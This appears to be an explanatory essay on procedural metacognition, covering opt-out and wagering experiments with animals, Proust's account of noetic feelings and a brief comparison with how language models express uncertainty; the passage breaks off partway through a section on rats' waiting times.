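# Procedural Metacognition Without Metarepresentation, in Minds and in Neural Networks

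## What metacognition means and where the dispute lies

Metacognition is, roughly, cognition about one's own cognition. A student uses it when she senses that she has not absorbed a chapter and rereads it, as does a person who stops trying to recall a name after judging that it will not come. Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring, which tracks how a cognitive process is going, and control, which changes what the person does as a result. They first studied it in adults, who can describe their doubts in words. Over the past three decades they have looked for it in monkeys, rats and infants, who cannot. Researchers now ask whether language models, which readily produce such descriptions, have it too.

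The disputed case is procedural metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive activity without representing one's mental states as mental states. Some philosophers and psychologists think it is common among animals, while others think the behaviour taken as evidence for it results from ordinary decisions about the world.

### A test that the subject may decline

Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, gave six monkeys a memory test that they could usually decline. On each trial a monkey touched five images in sequence, drawn by computer from a pool of six thousand. Two of the five then reappeared, and the monkey had to pick the one that had appeared earlier. Before it could touch either image, it had to press one of two symbols. The "accept" symbol opened the test, where a right choice earned two food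 pellets and a wrong one led to a blank screen and no food. The "decline" symbol skipped the test and guaranteed one pellet. On a third of the trials only the "accept" symbol appeared, which showed how accurate the monkeys were when they could not decline.

Psychologists call this an opt-out task. The monkeys were more accurate when more images had separated the pair in the original list, and they declined more often when fewer had. They also did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. Templer and colleagues concluded that the monkeys could introspect about their memories, and they tried to rule out simpler cues, such as a monkey noticing its own slowness and declining whenever it hesitated. The monkeys took longer to decline than to accept (1,565 against 1,367 milliseconds on average), but these times did not change with the number of intervening images, whereas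 the rate of declining did.

Suppose an internal state of the monkey varied with its chance of being right and guided which symbol it touched. That would leave open whether the state represents the monkey's memory or only the likely outcome of touching an image.

### When declining pays

It helps to work out what declining well requires of any subject. Let a right answer be worth 1, let a wrong answer cost L, and let declining pay a sure amount g. Write p for the chance that the answer would be right. A subject that answers gains 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so answering is worth on average

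p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L.

Answering beats declining when this is greater than g. Adding L to both sides and dividing by 1 + L gives the opt-out rule: answer only if

p > (g + L) / (1 + L).

With L = 1 and g = 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. A subject with a 70 per cent chance of being right should answer, since answering is worth 0.4 on average and declining is worth only 0.2. At 55 per cent, answering is worth 0.1, so the subject should decline.

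The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the payoffs. If the penalty for an error rises from 1 to 3, the threshold rises to 0.8. In an exam that takes no marks off for errors and gives none for blanks, L and g are both zero, and any guess with some chance of success is worth making. With two images on the screen, a monkey's blind guess was right half the time and so earned one pellet on average, the same as declining. Declining was worthwhile only because the monkeys disliked the blank screen. If a monkey minded the blank screen as much as losing half a pellet, then, counting the two-pellet prize as 1, g is 0.5 and L is 0.25, and the threshold is again 0.6.

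No term in the rule refers to a mental state. The payoffs are facts about the experiment, and p is the chance that a particular answer is correct. An experimenter who knew how many images had separated the pair, and how often the monkey usually got such pairs right, could decide for the monkey when to decline and do fairly well without knowing anything about its mental states that day.

The subject also does not need to have p itself. It can use any internal quantity that rises and falls with p, provided it sets the cutoff in the right place. Confidence, an internal estimate of the chance that an answer is correct, has two distinct properties. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. A subject whose signal is sensitive but badly calibrated can still decline well if it has learned from experience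 where to set the cutoff.

Joëlle Proust, the philosopher who has done most to defend procedural metacognition, describes what such learning involves in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019). An animal has to learn how well it generally does at a type of task, how to adjust that expectation to the current trial, and where to set the criterion for accepting or declining, given the stakes. Proust cites human experiments that support treating the criterion as separate from the other two. When the payoffs changed, people accepted or declined differently at the same level of uncertainty, but they still ranked the items by confidence in the same order.

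### The same choice in a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, that continues a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network converts the tokens into long lists of numbers and transforms these lists in a series of layers. The values it computes along the way are its internal activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary that it comes next. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again, building the answer one token at a time. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The pipeline is the model together with the outside software that samples, scores, selects or retries its outputs.

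A model that outputs "I don't know" has in effect taken the opt-out, and the same rule applies. It is less clear what could serve as p. The output probabilities are one candidate, but they apply to the next token rather than to the truth of the answer. A model may split its probability between "car" and "automobile" with no uncertainty about the object, or put nearly all of it on a wrong name. Other candidates are some pattern in the internal activations, or the agreement among several sampled answers, which the pipeline can measure from outside the model.

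### Representing a state, and representing it as a state

A representation is a state of a system that stands for something and can be wrong about it. For example, a process in the brain may use the average firing rate of a group of neurons in the visual cortex to represent the length of a line. If the rate is too high for the actual line, the process has misrepresented its length. Such a process is first-order because its contents concern the world or the task. A metarepresentation is a representation of a representation or of a cognitive process. The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams illustrate the contrast in *Comparative Metacognition* (2019). The thought that the left-hand line is longer is first-order, while the thought "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is higher-order because it is about a state of the thinker.

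A creature can also represent a thing without representing it as the thing it is. Carruthers and Williams imagine someone who sees a shadowy shape in a forest and thinks, "That might be dangerous." The shape is a bear, so the thought is about a bear, even though it doesn't use the concept of a bear. In the same way, a creature might have a thought about its own uncertainty without classing it as uncertainty, or as anything mental. Carruthers and Williams also describe a possible kind of inner perception that registers a cognitive process without concepts, much as the eye registers a colour. They insist that in both cases the creature still represents its own cognition, just as a perception of a colour represents that colour.

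When a monkey presses "decline", the state behind its choice might have any of several contents. It might concern only the outcome, that touching one of these images will probably bring a blank screen. It might reflect how weak the memory is without involving any concept of memory. Or it might be the thought "I don't remember which came first", which would make the choice a case of conceptual metacognition, meaning judgments about one's own mind that use concepts such as belief, memory or uncertainty. Few in the debate credit monkeys with this last kind of thought. All these contents could produce the same pattern of choices under the opt-out rule, so counting declined trials does not show which one the monkey has.

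A person who says "I am unsure" normally has the concept of being unsure, so the words are decent evidence of a conceptual judgment. A language model can output the same sentence because that sentence often follows certain kinds of questions in the human writing it was trained on. We therefore need separate evidence to establish whether any state of the network represents the network's own uncertainty.

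### How the word acquired two definitions

Psychologists were measuring metacognition before it had that name. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, on the feeling of knowing an answer that one cannot recall. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) credit Hart with the first empirical research on this feeling. People first tried to recall the answer to a question, then judged whether they would recognise it, and finally took a multiple-choice test. Their feelings predicted fairly well which of the unrecalled answers they would recognise. Hart explained the feeling's usefulness by proposing a process that monitors memory, and reasoned that a storage system that sometimes fails would need such a process to work efficiently.

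The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term in the following decade. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, recounts that he coined "metamemory" and "metacognition" by analogy with "metalanguage", the logicians' word for a language that describes another language. The analogy implied that metacognition is about other cognition. For Flavell, metamemory was a person's "knowledge and awareness" of their own memory, and in 1975 he and Henry Wellman called metacognition a form of social cognition, closely related to understanding other people. On this view, small children had little metacognition. They overrated their own abilities, and psychologists did not expect metacognitive skill before about the age of five, when children become able to attribute mental states to themselves.

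A separate line of thought came from the study of control. In 1960 George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram analysed behaviour as feedback loops: test the current state against the desired one, act to reduce any difference, and repeat until there is none. Someone driving a nail checks whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes if it is not, and checks again. This requires a goal and a comparison, but no thoughts about thoughts.

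Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, combined the two ideas in the framework that most researchers have since adopted. They split cognition into an object-level, where remembering and learning happen, and a meta-level that monitors and controls it. In monitoring, information flows from the object-level to the meta-level, while in control it flows the other way and changes what the object-level does. They compared the two to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. Only one level can be "meta" to the other, so if two department chairmen tell each other about their departments, neither is "meta" to the other.

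Studying illustrates the framework. The learner sets a target level of mastery, judges how well they have learned an item, and keeps studying until that judgment reaches the target. The learner can follow these steps even when the judgments are inaccurate. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but later recalled 49 per cent of the items.

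Both sides of the dispute cite this framework, and each can find support in it. Its definitions of monitoring and control refer only to flows of information and do not require the meta-level to represent anything as mental. But Nelson and Narens also held that the meta-level contains a "dynamic model" of the object-level, because they thought a system could not steer a changing process toward a goal without one. A model of a cognitive process looks very much like a representation of it. Their data on monitoring also came mainly from people's reports about their own minds, so the human research dealt almost entirely with subjects who had mental concepts.

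Metacognition can be defined by function or by content. By function, it is the set of abilities that let an individual monitor and control its own cognitive activity. Proust (2019) prefers this definition because it leaves open how the monitoring works, and objects that building second-order thought into the word makes "theory a matter of definition" and decides in advance what experiments should find out. By content, a process is metacognitive only if it is about another cognitive process. Carruthers and Williams defend this reading as the standard one in research on people. They point out that control is too weak a test, since attention directs and modulates perception, yet nobody calls attention metacognition.

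Each definition has a drawback. The functional one may be too broad. Critics ask why, if an unconscious predictive process can be metacognitive, the process that keeps a person upright does not count too. Proust (2025) answers that metacognition assesses the quality of information in activities such as remembering and problem-solving, and that metacognitive feelings, unlike the regulation of balance, are conscious. The first criterion is more useful because it ties the word to activities whose goal is information, and it can be applied to a machine. Applying the second to a machine would require settling the much harder question of whether the machine has conscious feelings.

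The content definition requires us to say what an internal state is about, and behaviour doesn't determine that. The Greek origin of "meta" doesn't settle what metacognition means either, since the 2025 encyclopaedia entry translates it as "about", while a footnote in the 2019 article lists "after", "above" and "between" and explicitly rules out "about".

In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, a reply to comparative psychologists, Carruthers proposes dropping the word "metacognition". He suggests distinguishing executive processes, which monitor and control other processes, from metarepresentational ones, and asking separately which animals have each. He also describes the monkey's strategy without mental terms. The monkey takes the test only if a certain image was on the screen, and otherwise declines. Its memory supplies a fact about the screen, and nothing has to represent that memory as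 a memory. This is clearer, but it leaves open whether a monkey that declines when its memory is faint is responding to what the memory shows about the screen or to the faintness itself.

The main parties disagree about that choice. Proust holds that feelings produced by features of how a task is processed, such as ease or speed, guide the decision without any concept of mind, and that this is metacognition in the full sense. Carruthers holds that animals, and people in such tasks, decline because the risky option looks bad to them, which requires no representation of their own cognition. The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes a position between them. In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (2014), Shea, Boldt and colleagues reserve the word "metacognition" for control that uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process, but they allow that representation to be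 simple, unconscious and widespread among animals.

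## How processing cues can guide decisions: Proust's account

A man meets a former neighbour in the street and cannot recall her name, but he feels that he knows it and keeps trying. This feeling cannot come from checking that the name is correct, because he has not recalled it.

Proust (2016), in *How does metacognition work?*, compares three explanations of how someone trying to recall a name could judge their chances of success. They might perceive the stored name directly through an inner sense. They might infer what they know from their sensory states and background beliefs, using concepts such as memory and knowledge, as Carruthers holds. Or they might rely on how the search is going, without any access to the name. Proust defends the last explanation. She cites the psychologist Asher Koriat's finding that people can strongly feel they know an answer regardless of whether the fragments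 that come to mind are right, which direct access to the answer would not produce.

Proust defended this theory at length in *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013). Michaelian (2015), in a review of the book, uses Proust's terms to describe the dispute between "evaluativists" like her and "attributivists", who treat metacognition as a special case of a general capacity to attribute mental states to anyone.

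### Cues from the activity

The man has to start searching before there is anything to judge. The search has features that do not depend on which name it yields. Some time passes before one or more candidates come to mind, such as Helen, Ellen and Elaine. The search may settle on one of them or keep switching. In her 2019 article, Proust takes three cues from Koriat's work, which are onset delay, total duration and the number of competing candidates. In 2016 she had already added two cues from recordings of single neurons in rats, the intensity of the neural activity and its coherence. Firing rates were higher when the rats performed at chance, and activity that stayed incoherent predicted failure.

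Psychologists group most of these features under fluency, the ease or speed with which information is processed. A name that comes to mind immediately is usually right, because people retrieve well-learned names quickly. A search that produces three names is less promising, because at most one of them can be right. These cues only correlate with success, but a system that has learned the correlations can predict its own success without checking any answer.

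In metacognition as Proust defines it, one subsystem evaluates another, so the evaluating subsystem must receive information about how the other is running. Some adjustments to unreliable information do not meet this condition. Nagel (2014) gives an example in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, a commentary on Proust's book. As darkness falls, people rely less on sight and more on touch and hearing, and they weight each sense almost optimally. The brain seems to need no separate monitor for this. Noisy visual input makes a wider spread of neurons fire, which automatically weakens the influence of vision on the combined estimate.

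### From comparison to feeling

Five seconds is a long time to spend recalling one's own telephone number but a short time to spend solving a crossword clue, so a cue such as delay is useful only when there is a standard to compare it with. *The Representational Structure of Feelings* (Proust, 2015) treats every feeling, from thirst to fear, as the output of a comparator, a mechanism that registers how far an observed value departs from the expected one. Noetic feelings are those that arise this way during cognitive tasks. *Epistemic feelings, epistemic emotions* (Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian, 2014) calls them "epistemic feelings".

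Some noetic feelings are predictive, such as the feeling of knowing, which Hart studied. The strength of a tip-of-the-tongue feeling also helps indicate whether to keep searching. Other feelings concern a result already reached. When a name comes to mind, a feeling of rightness leads the person to accept it, and a feeling of uncertainty leads them to doubt it.

Proust proposes that feelings have their own format. A noetic feeling has a time, a valence (pleasant or unpleasant), an intensity on a scale from 0 to 1, and a motivation to act. For the man in the street, the feeling might be "now, pleasant, 0.8, keep searching" or, if the search were going badly, "now, unpleasant, 0.6, give up". Nothing in this format stands for memory, a name or the man himself. The body carries part of the information. For example, a feeling of not remembering goes with activity in a muscle used for frowning,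 although the person does not know the muscle is involved.

Proust says that such a feeling expresses an affordance. She adapts the term from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for the possibilities of action that an environment offers an animal. Here the possibility is cognitive, such as being able to retrieve the name.

Proust gives two reasons why the output should be a feeling. Feelings come in degrees, which suits decisions about how long to persist, and conscious feelings give the agent a common currency for weighing uncertainty against reward, risk and effort. The second reason is less secure. In a 2016 reply to a reader, she called the question of why noetic feelings are conscious a difficult issue that she was still trying to solve. In the same exchange, she said that squinting expresses metacognitive monitoring whether or not the person notices it, because people squint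 in order to see better. She excluded the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light because it protects the eye and does not aim at information. Unnoticed squinting would fail the test of consciousness that she later used to distinguish metacognition from automatic regulation.

### What the system has to learn

In Proust's account, a subject's general success rate at a type of task gives it a calibration standard for how likely it is to succeed. Its way of adjusting that expectation to the current trial is a resolution standard. Resolution is similar to sensitivity. The subject also has to learn where to set the threshold.

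Suppose a student has answered 70 per cent of past geography questions correctly, which sets her general expectation. The next question is about a river, and she finds it slow going, with three names competing. She was right on about half of the past questions that went like this, so her confidence should fall to 0.5. With the payoffs used earlier (a wrong answer costs 1 and declining pays 0.2), the threshold is 0.6 and she should decline. If the examiner then drops the penalty for errors, her chance of being right stays the same, but the threshold falls to 0.2 and she should answer.

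Payoffs affect only the threshold. Proust therefore argues that ordinary reward learning, in which a stimulus gains value from the rewards that follow it, can explain only part of how a subject learns the threshold and does not explain the other two kinds of learning, in which the subject learns which cues predict success. The subject learns this from external feedback, such as an examiner's mark, and from internal feedback, which the activity itself supplies.

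Proust uses the idea of a confidence prediction error to explain how internal feedback could teach anything. The system keeps a running average of its confidence on past trials of a task and compares each new trial with it. If m is the average, c is confidence on the present trial and α is a small learning rate, then the simplest rule is

error = c − m, and new m = m + α × error.

If average confidence is 0.70, present confidence is 0.50 and the learning rate is 0.1, the error is −0.20 and the new average is 0.68. The subject has learned, without feedback on the answer, that this task may be harder than expected. Proust cites studies linking such errors to the ventral striatum and the ventral tegmental area. These regions are also central to learning from reward, so their involvement does not show that learning from confidence is distinct from learning from reward.

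Internal feedback is not enough for someone to learn which cues go with success. At some point, they also need feedback from the world. A student who had learned the wrong capital for Australia and always recalled it instantly would be highly confident every time. Because her confidence would match its average, she would get no error signal and would never discover her mistake. Proust accepts this. On her account, the past trials in the average are pairings of confidence with outcomes, and she wrote in 2016 that environmental feedback plays a major part in whether confidence is calibrated well or badly.

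The same cue can also call for opposite conclusions. A student who spends an hour on a page because the exam matters tends to become more confident of knowing it, since people's confidence rises with the effort they choose to put in. If she spends the hour because she finds the page hard to learn, the time should lower her confidence. Psychologists call the first influence goal-driven and the second data-driven. Elapsed time alone cannot distinguish the two, so the comparison must take into account the reason for the effort.

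### The two-accumulator model

In her book, Proust proposes a mechanism that could run this loop. In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, another commentary on the book, Langland-Hassan describes it as a pair of "adaptive accumulator modules". The first gathers evidence for two options, and the subject chooses the one whose evidence reaches a set level first. The second adjusts that level according to how often the subject succeeded or failed when acting on it. Michaelian adds that the accumulators let the subject compute the difference between expected and observed confidence.

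In one example, a subject judges whether a screen of dots is dense or sparse. Each glimpse adds evidence to a count for "dense" or a count for "sparse", and the first count to reach 10 decides the answer. "Dense" wins 10 to 3 on one trial and 10 to 9 on another, so the answer is the same but the margin drops from 7 to 1. The margin can serve as observed confidence. If experience has set the expected margin at 5, the first trial is 2 above expectation and the second is 4 below it.

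The second accumulator adds up these differences over many trials. If margins keep falling short, it raises the level needed for a decision from 10 to, say, 13, so the subject looks longer before answering. If margins keep exceeding expectation, it lowers the level and the subject answers faster. On a single trial, the subject could also decline to answer if the margin is far below the standard.

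For Proust, this shows that monitoring is separate from choosing, because the information that determines the choice differs from the information used to assess uncertainty about it. The arithmetic supports her, since the margins of 7 and 1 accompanied the same choice. But it leaves open how to describe the second accumulator, and Langland-Hassan points out that one could equally say it tracks the difficulty of the question.

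### How the loop differs from a thought about a thought

Proust had already argued in 2007 that metacognition and metarepresentation work differently. She thought that, of the two, only metacognition has causal contiguity, epistemic transparency and procedural reflexivity, and only metarepresentation has open-ended recursion and inferential promiscuity.

Causal contiguity means that the evaluation is in direct causal contact with the process it evaluates. The man judges his chances of recalling the name by trying to recall it, and the attempt produces the cues. A historian needs no such contact with Napoleon's thinking to believe that Napoleon expected to win at Waterloo.

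In 2015, Proust defined a state as transparent if its content is accessible to the person in it. Someone who feels that a chess problem is going badly has the problem in mind. By contrast, a person can report that a colleague believes a certain tensor is symmetric without knowing what a tensor is.

Procedural reflexivity means that an evaluation applies to the subject's own thinking because of how the evaluation arises. The man's feeling concerns his own search because that search caused it, and he does not need to think "I" for this to be so. In a metarepresentation, the thinker has to specify whose state it is and can get this wrong. Someone with amnesia might read his old diary and think "this writer was unsure of everything" without realising that he wrote it.

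Recursion is the ability to embed one thought in another without a fixed limit, as in "Ann suspects that Bob doubts that Carol knows". Feelings do not nest like this. The man may feel unsure of a name, but he cannot embed that feeling in a feeling about Bob's feeling. A control system could have a second monitor that checks the first, but each extra level would need its own mechanism and learned standard, whereas a speaker can add levels using the same few concepts.

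A thought is inferentially promiscuous if it can combine with any other belief the thinker has. "I don't know when the pharmacy closes" combines with "Bob works there" to suggest asking Bob, and with "I promised to collect the prescription" to suggest apologising. By itself, the feeling of uncertainty prompts a pause or another try. The person can use it in reasoning about promises only after putting it into concepts.

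These contrasts make a good case that a monkey could have the loop without thoughts like "I don't remember". They make a weaker case that it could have the loop without the non-conceptual inner perception that Carruthers and Williams describe, because such perception could still be a metarepresentation even if it didn't nest or combine freely with beliefs. The contrasts also raise a problem for Proust, which Michaelian points out in his review: the more she separates the two capacities, the less reason there is to call both of them metacognition.

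### Vehicle and content

A representation has a content, which is what it is about, and a vehicle, which is the state or process that carries the content. A road sign's content may be that the bridge is closed, while its faded paint belongs to the vehicle. A driver who slows down because the sign is hard to read is responding to the vehicle. Proust thinks that noetic feelings likewise respond to the vehicles of memory and perception. In her book she writes that they "express dynamic properties in the cognitive vehicle", such as speed and coherence.

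She supports this by noting that people apply fluency to nearly any mental activity, including some where it predicts badly, as when students take the ease of studying something now as a sign that they will remember it later. She argues that people would apply a feeling of fluency more selectively if it represented the particular state it came from, such as remembering rather than perceiving. A metarepresentation, as Proust uses the word, refers to the content of another representation. Noetic feelings do not, so she concludes that they are not metarepresentations.

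Langland-Hassan replies that this does not fit Proust's own model. The two accumulators carry out a computation that could run in silicon as well as in neurons. The values that lead the system to one evaluation or another would be the same in both, while the neural details only reflect how animals happen to be built. Langland-Hassan therefore argues that it would be a mistake to hold that the later stage represents neural properties rather than the content of the states it evaluates.

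The objection applies to some of Proust's wording. In 2016 she wrote that "only the neural dynamics are used to predict success", which, taken literally, would restrict the theory to creatures with neurons. But the cues could also be features of processing that are neither neural properties nor contents. Onset delay, the number of competing names and the margin between two counts are features that a silicon system could share, and none of them is what the processing is about. In the dots example, the margin can be 7 whether "dense" or "sparse" wins. Koriat's examples of vehicle information are mostly features of this kind. Proust's 2016 remark that metacognition is defined "by its specific function" also fits this reading better than a neural one. On this reading, a computer program could run the loop even without firing rates.

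This repair weakens Proust's denial that noetic feelings are metarepresentations. The signal's function is to register how a cognitive process is running, so if it represents anything, it represents that process. That makes it a metarepresentation on the broad definition used earlier, which includes representations of processes. Proust can deny this only on her narrower definition, which requires reference to content. She herself called the cues "second-order features" in 2016. Much of her disagreement with people who speak of non-conceptual metarepresentation is therefore about how to define the word.

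### When the cue misleads

The loop works only when the cue comes from its usual source. Nagel describes a 1991 study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues that broke this link. They asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively and felt at ease, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Pilot tests had shown that most people find six examples fairly easy to think of and twelve difficult. The people who recalled twelve rated themselves as significantly less assertive than those who recalled six, even though they had produced twice as much evidence of being assertive.

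They were right that the task was hard, but they took the difficulty as a sign that they had few such memories, when the real cause was the length of the list. Fluency can also mislead people about truth. They are more inclined to believe an obscure trivia statement if they have seen it before or if it appears in a sharper colour contrast. Repetition is a reasonable cue in ordinary life, where people hear truths repeated more often than falsehoods, but it misleads them when an experimenter repeats a falsehood.

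Proust calls a noetic feeling integral when it carries information about how the task will turn out, and incidental when it rests on cues that are not valid for the task. A person cannot tell the two apart by how they feel. Knowing that a feeling is incidental does not make it go away at once. She compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. In her view, beliefs can take over from a feeling in controlling action but cannot fully suppress the feeling.

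Proust does not think that an incidental feeling is literally false. She argued in 2015 that a system can misrepresent something only if it can attribute properties to particular objects, which takes concepts, and that feelings do not do this. An outside observer can still describe what the feeling is for and say that it has failed. This leaves her with an awkward choice. A state that could never be wrong would not be a representation in the usual sense, but a state that can fail at its function looks very much like one that can be wrong. The theory reads more naturally if she accepts that feelings can be wrong, because a feeling can have a function without the subject having concepts, and having a function is enough for it to go wrong.

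Nagel draws a different lesson from a further version of the experiment by Schwarz and colleagues. Participants did the recall task while listening to music, and the experimenters told them that the music either helped or hindered this sort of recall. People who could attribute their difficulty to the music no longer rated themselves as less assertive after producing twelve examples. Nagel takes this to show that fluency may guide thinking only when people take it to be about one of their own mental states, such as remembering. If so, the procedure that Proust describes would depend on the concepts of mental states that she wants to do without.

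The result shows that adults can use beliefs about their own minds to discount a feeling, which Proust accepts, but not that a feeling needs such beliefs to have an effect. Another experiment that Nagel reports suggests that it doesn't. In 2007 Christian Unkelbach gave people a short training period with feedback in which statements in high-contrast colours were false. Afterwards they more often judged easily processed statements to be false, reversing the usual effect, without reporting any awareness that colour contrast had influenced them. The reversal carried over to black-on-white statements that felt easier only because they had flashed on the screen earlier, so the participants had learned something about fluency in general. Nagel compares this to a cat learning that the sound of a can opener means food, which it can do without any belief about its own mind.

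## Opt-out and persistence experiments with animals, infants and adults

If a feeling of ease or difficulty can guide adults without any belief about their own minds, it might also guide creatures that have no such beliefs. Psychologists look for this in animals and infants by recording whether they decline a test, or how long they keep waiting or searching after a choice. But an animal could do these things for simpler reasons, and much of the work in this field has gone into ruling out those reasons.

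### Hampton's rules

In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), the psychologist Robert Hampton distinguished private from public mechanisms of metacognition. A psychologist who wonders whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book uses a private mechanism, because she has to try to recall it and nobody else can do this for her. If a friend asks whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, she can use a public mechanism, judging from her training, and the friend could judge about as well. Hampton argued that because animals cannot report private states, researchers can infer a private mechanism only by ruling out the public ones.

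Hampton listed four criteria for metacognitive behaviour and three public mechanisms that could produce it. Proust arranges them as seven rules.

| Rule | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. The experimenter can score a primary behaviour for accuracy. | The subject simply prefers one option, whatever its chance of success. |
| 2. Accuracy varies. | The subject has a fixed habit and nothing to monitor. |
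| 3. The subject has a secondary behaviour, such as declining, that regulates the primary one. | Slowness and errors on hard trials are direct effects of difficulty. |
| 4. The secondary behaviour improves performance. | The subject declines at random or because it likes the sure reward. |
| 5. Response competition does not produce the secondary behaviour. | The subject declines only because no answer attracts it strongly. |
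| 6. Environmental cues do not produce it. | The subject has learned that certain stimuli or delays seldom pay. |
| 7. Behavioural cues do not produce it. | The subject has learned that its own hesitation seldom pays. |

Response competition can occur when the decline symbol is available alongside the answers. An animal that knows the answer reaches for it immediately, but one that doesn't has no strong pull toward any answer, so it is more likely to touch whatever else is available, including the decline symbol. Experimenters can prevent this by offering the choice to decline before or after the test.

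The seventh rule fits badly with Proust's theory, in which processing speed is one of the main cues. Hampton counts a slow response as a public cue because an onlooker could time it. Proust replies that the signal originates in neural processing and that the feeling it produces is private. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, add that people may also rely on external cues when they judge their own minds, so it is questionable to disqualify animals automatically for doing the same. The rule makes sense as part of a test for direct access to a memory, but it is too strict for a test of procedural metacognition, because a monkey that had learned to distrust its slow answers would be doing roughly what Proust describes.

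### Declining a hard test

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such experiment in 1995, with a bottlenose dolphin. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, describe how the dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easier one. The dolphin used it most for tones 14 hertz below 2,100, a difference of about an eighth of a semitone. He wavered on hard trials. On easy ones he swam to the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics.

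Hampton pointed out that all three public mechanisms could explain the dolphin's behavior. The dolphin could have learned that tones just below 2,100 hertz seldom led to a reward, or used his own wavering as a cue. Response competition was also possible, because the third paddle was available at the same time as the other two.

In 1997, Shields, Smith and Washburn tried to remove the dependence on particular stimuli. Their monkeys judged whether two rectangles of lit pixels were equally dense. The experimenters mixed several overall densities, so no single density marked a trial as hard. Two monkeys declined trials most often where "same" and "different" were hardest to tell apart, and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six humans. Smith and colleagues concluded that no simple stimulus could have prompted the monkeys to decline, because the relevant cue was an abstract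 relation. Hampton still grouped the experiment with the dolphin study, and the size of the difference between the rectangles was visible on the screen. The match with humans does not settle the matter either, since two species can behave alike for different reasons.

In 1998 the same three researchers tested monkeys' memory. The monkeys saw four random polygons in a row and then judged whether a fifth shape was one of them. They remembered the first and last polygons better than the middle ones, and they declined more tests of the middle ones. The experimenters chose the shapes at random from a set of 101, and nothing on the screen showed where in the list a shape had appeared. This ruled out environmental cues as an explanation for declining, but not slowness or response competition. One monkey, Baker, often declined when the shape had not been in the list, although he was usually right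 on those trials. Hampton suggested checking whether Baker was slow on those trials, which would support the idea that he was using his own response time.

In Hampton's 2001 experiment, a monkey decided whether to take a memory test before seeing it. *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness* (Shea and Heyes, 2009) describes the procedure. The monkey saw one of four pictures, from a set that changed every day. The screen then went blank for between 12.5 and 200 seconds, after which the monkey could touch a "test" flag or an "escape" flag. The test flag brought up all four pictures, and choosing the original earned a peanut. The escape flag earned a pellet of ordinary monkey food, which the monkey liked less. On about a third of the trials, only the test flag appeared.

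The monkey escaped more often after longer delays, but it must have done more than judge the time and learn that tests after long delays usually went badly. Hampton found that accuracy fell with delay on forced tests but stayed high on chosen ones, so the monkey must have used something that varied between trials with the same delay. Suppose that after 100 seconds it still remembers the picture on half the trials and otherwise guesses among the four. It would then score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 63 per cent, on forced tests. If it decided by the delay alone, it would forget just as often on chosen tests and score 63 per cent on those too. If it escaped whenever the memory was gone, it would score 100 per cent on chosen tests.

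On some trials Hampton showed no picture at the start, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. They chose before seeing the test pictures, so response competition and hesitation over the answers could not explain their choices. Hampton mentioned one remaining possibility, that the monkeys recognised an attentive bodily state, such as a posture or level of arousal, that went with good memory. To explain the trials without a picture, this state would have to begin only when a picture appeared.

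Shea and Heyes wanted to see the full pattern in more than one monkey, and later studies partly met this request. Subias and colleagues report several studies in which monkeys declined more often after longer delays or when they had seen no sample. In another experiment, researchers disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to its brain, and it still used the escape response appropriately. The pulses did not change the screen, so the monkey could not have learned from it that its memory was worse.

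### Betting on an answer

*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a memory task in which Kornell, Son and Terrace asked monkeys to judge an answer they had already given. A monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether it was right, it touched a high-confidence or a low-confidence icon. The high-confidence icon earned a large reward only if the answer was correct, while the low-confidence icon always earned a small one. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after correct answers than after errors.

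The monkeys Kornell and colleagues tested had learned to bet on their perceptual judgments, and they kept betting sensibly when the experimenters changed the stimuli and then moved them to a memory test. A learned dislike of certain pictures could not have carried over, but the use of slowness as a cue could have, because hard trials take longer in both kinds of test. Kornell and colleagues found that slow responses went with errors and small bets.

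Subias and colleagues describe a later experiment by Cai and colleagues in which monkeys did not use their reaction times to judge their performance unless the experimenters disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Monkeys can therefore use slowness as a cue, but in that experiment they normally relied on something else. Other researchers found that temporarily switching off parts of the frontal cortex impaired monkeys' judgments about their memory but not their performance on the memory test.

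Confidence can also change while accuracy stays the same. *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) cites an experiment in which monkeys were more confident about high-contrast pictures than low-contrast ones, although they remembered both equally well. Monkeys that based their confidence only on inspecting their memory should not have shown this difference. The result fits the view that ease of processing drives confidence, since high-contrast pictures are easier to process whether or not the monkey will remember them.

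### Waiting for a reward and protecting one

Psychologists can also measure how long an animal is willing to wait for the outcome of a choice. Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to indicate which of two mixed odours was stronger. The reward came after a delay of several seconds, during which a rat could abandon the trial and start a new one by returning to the port that delivered the odours. The researchers used the time a rat waited as a measure of its confidence.

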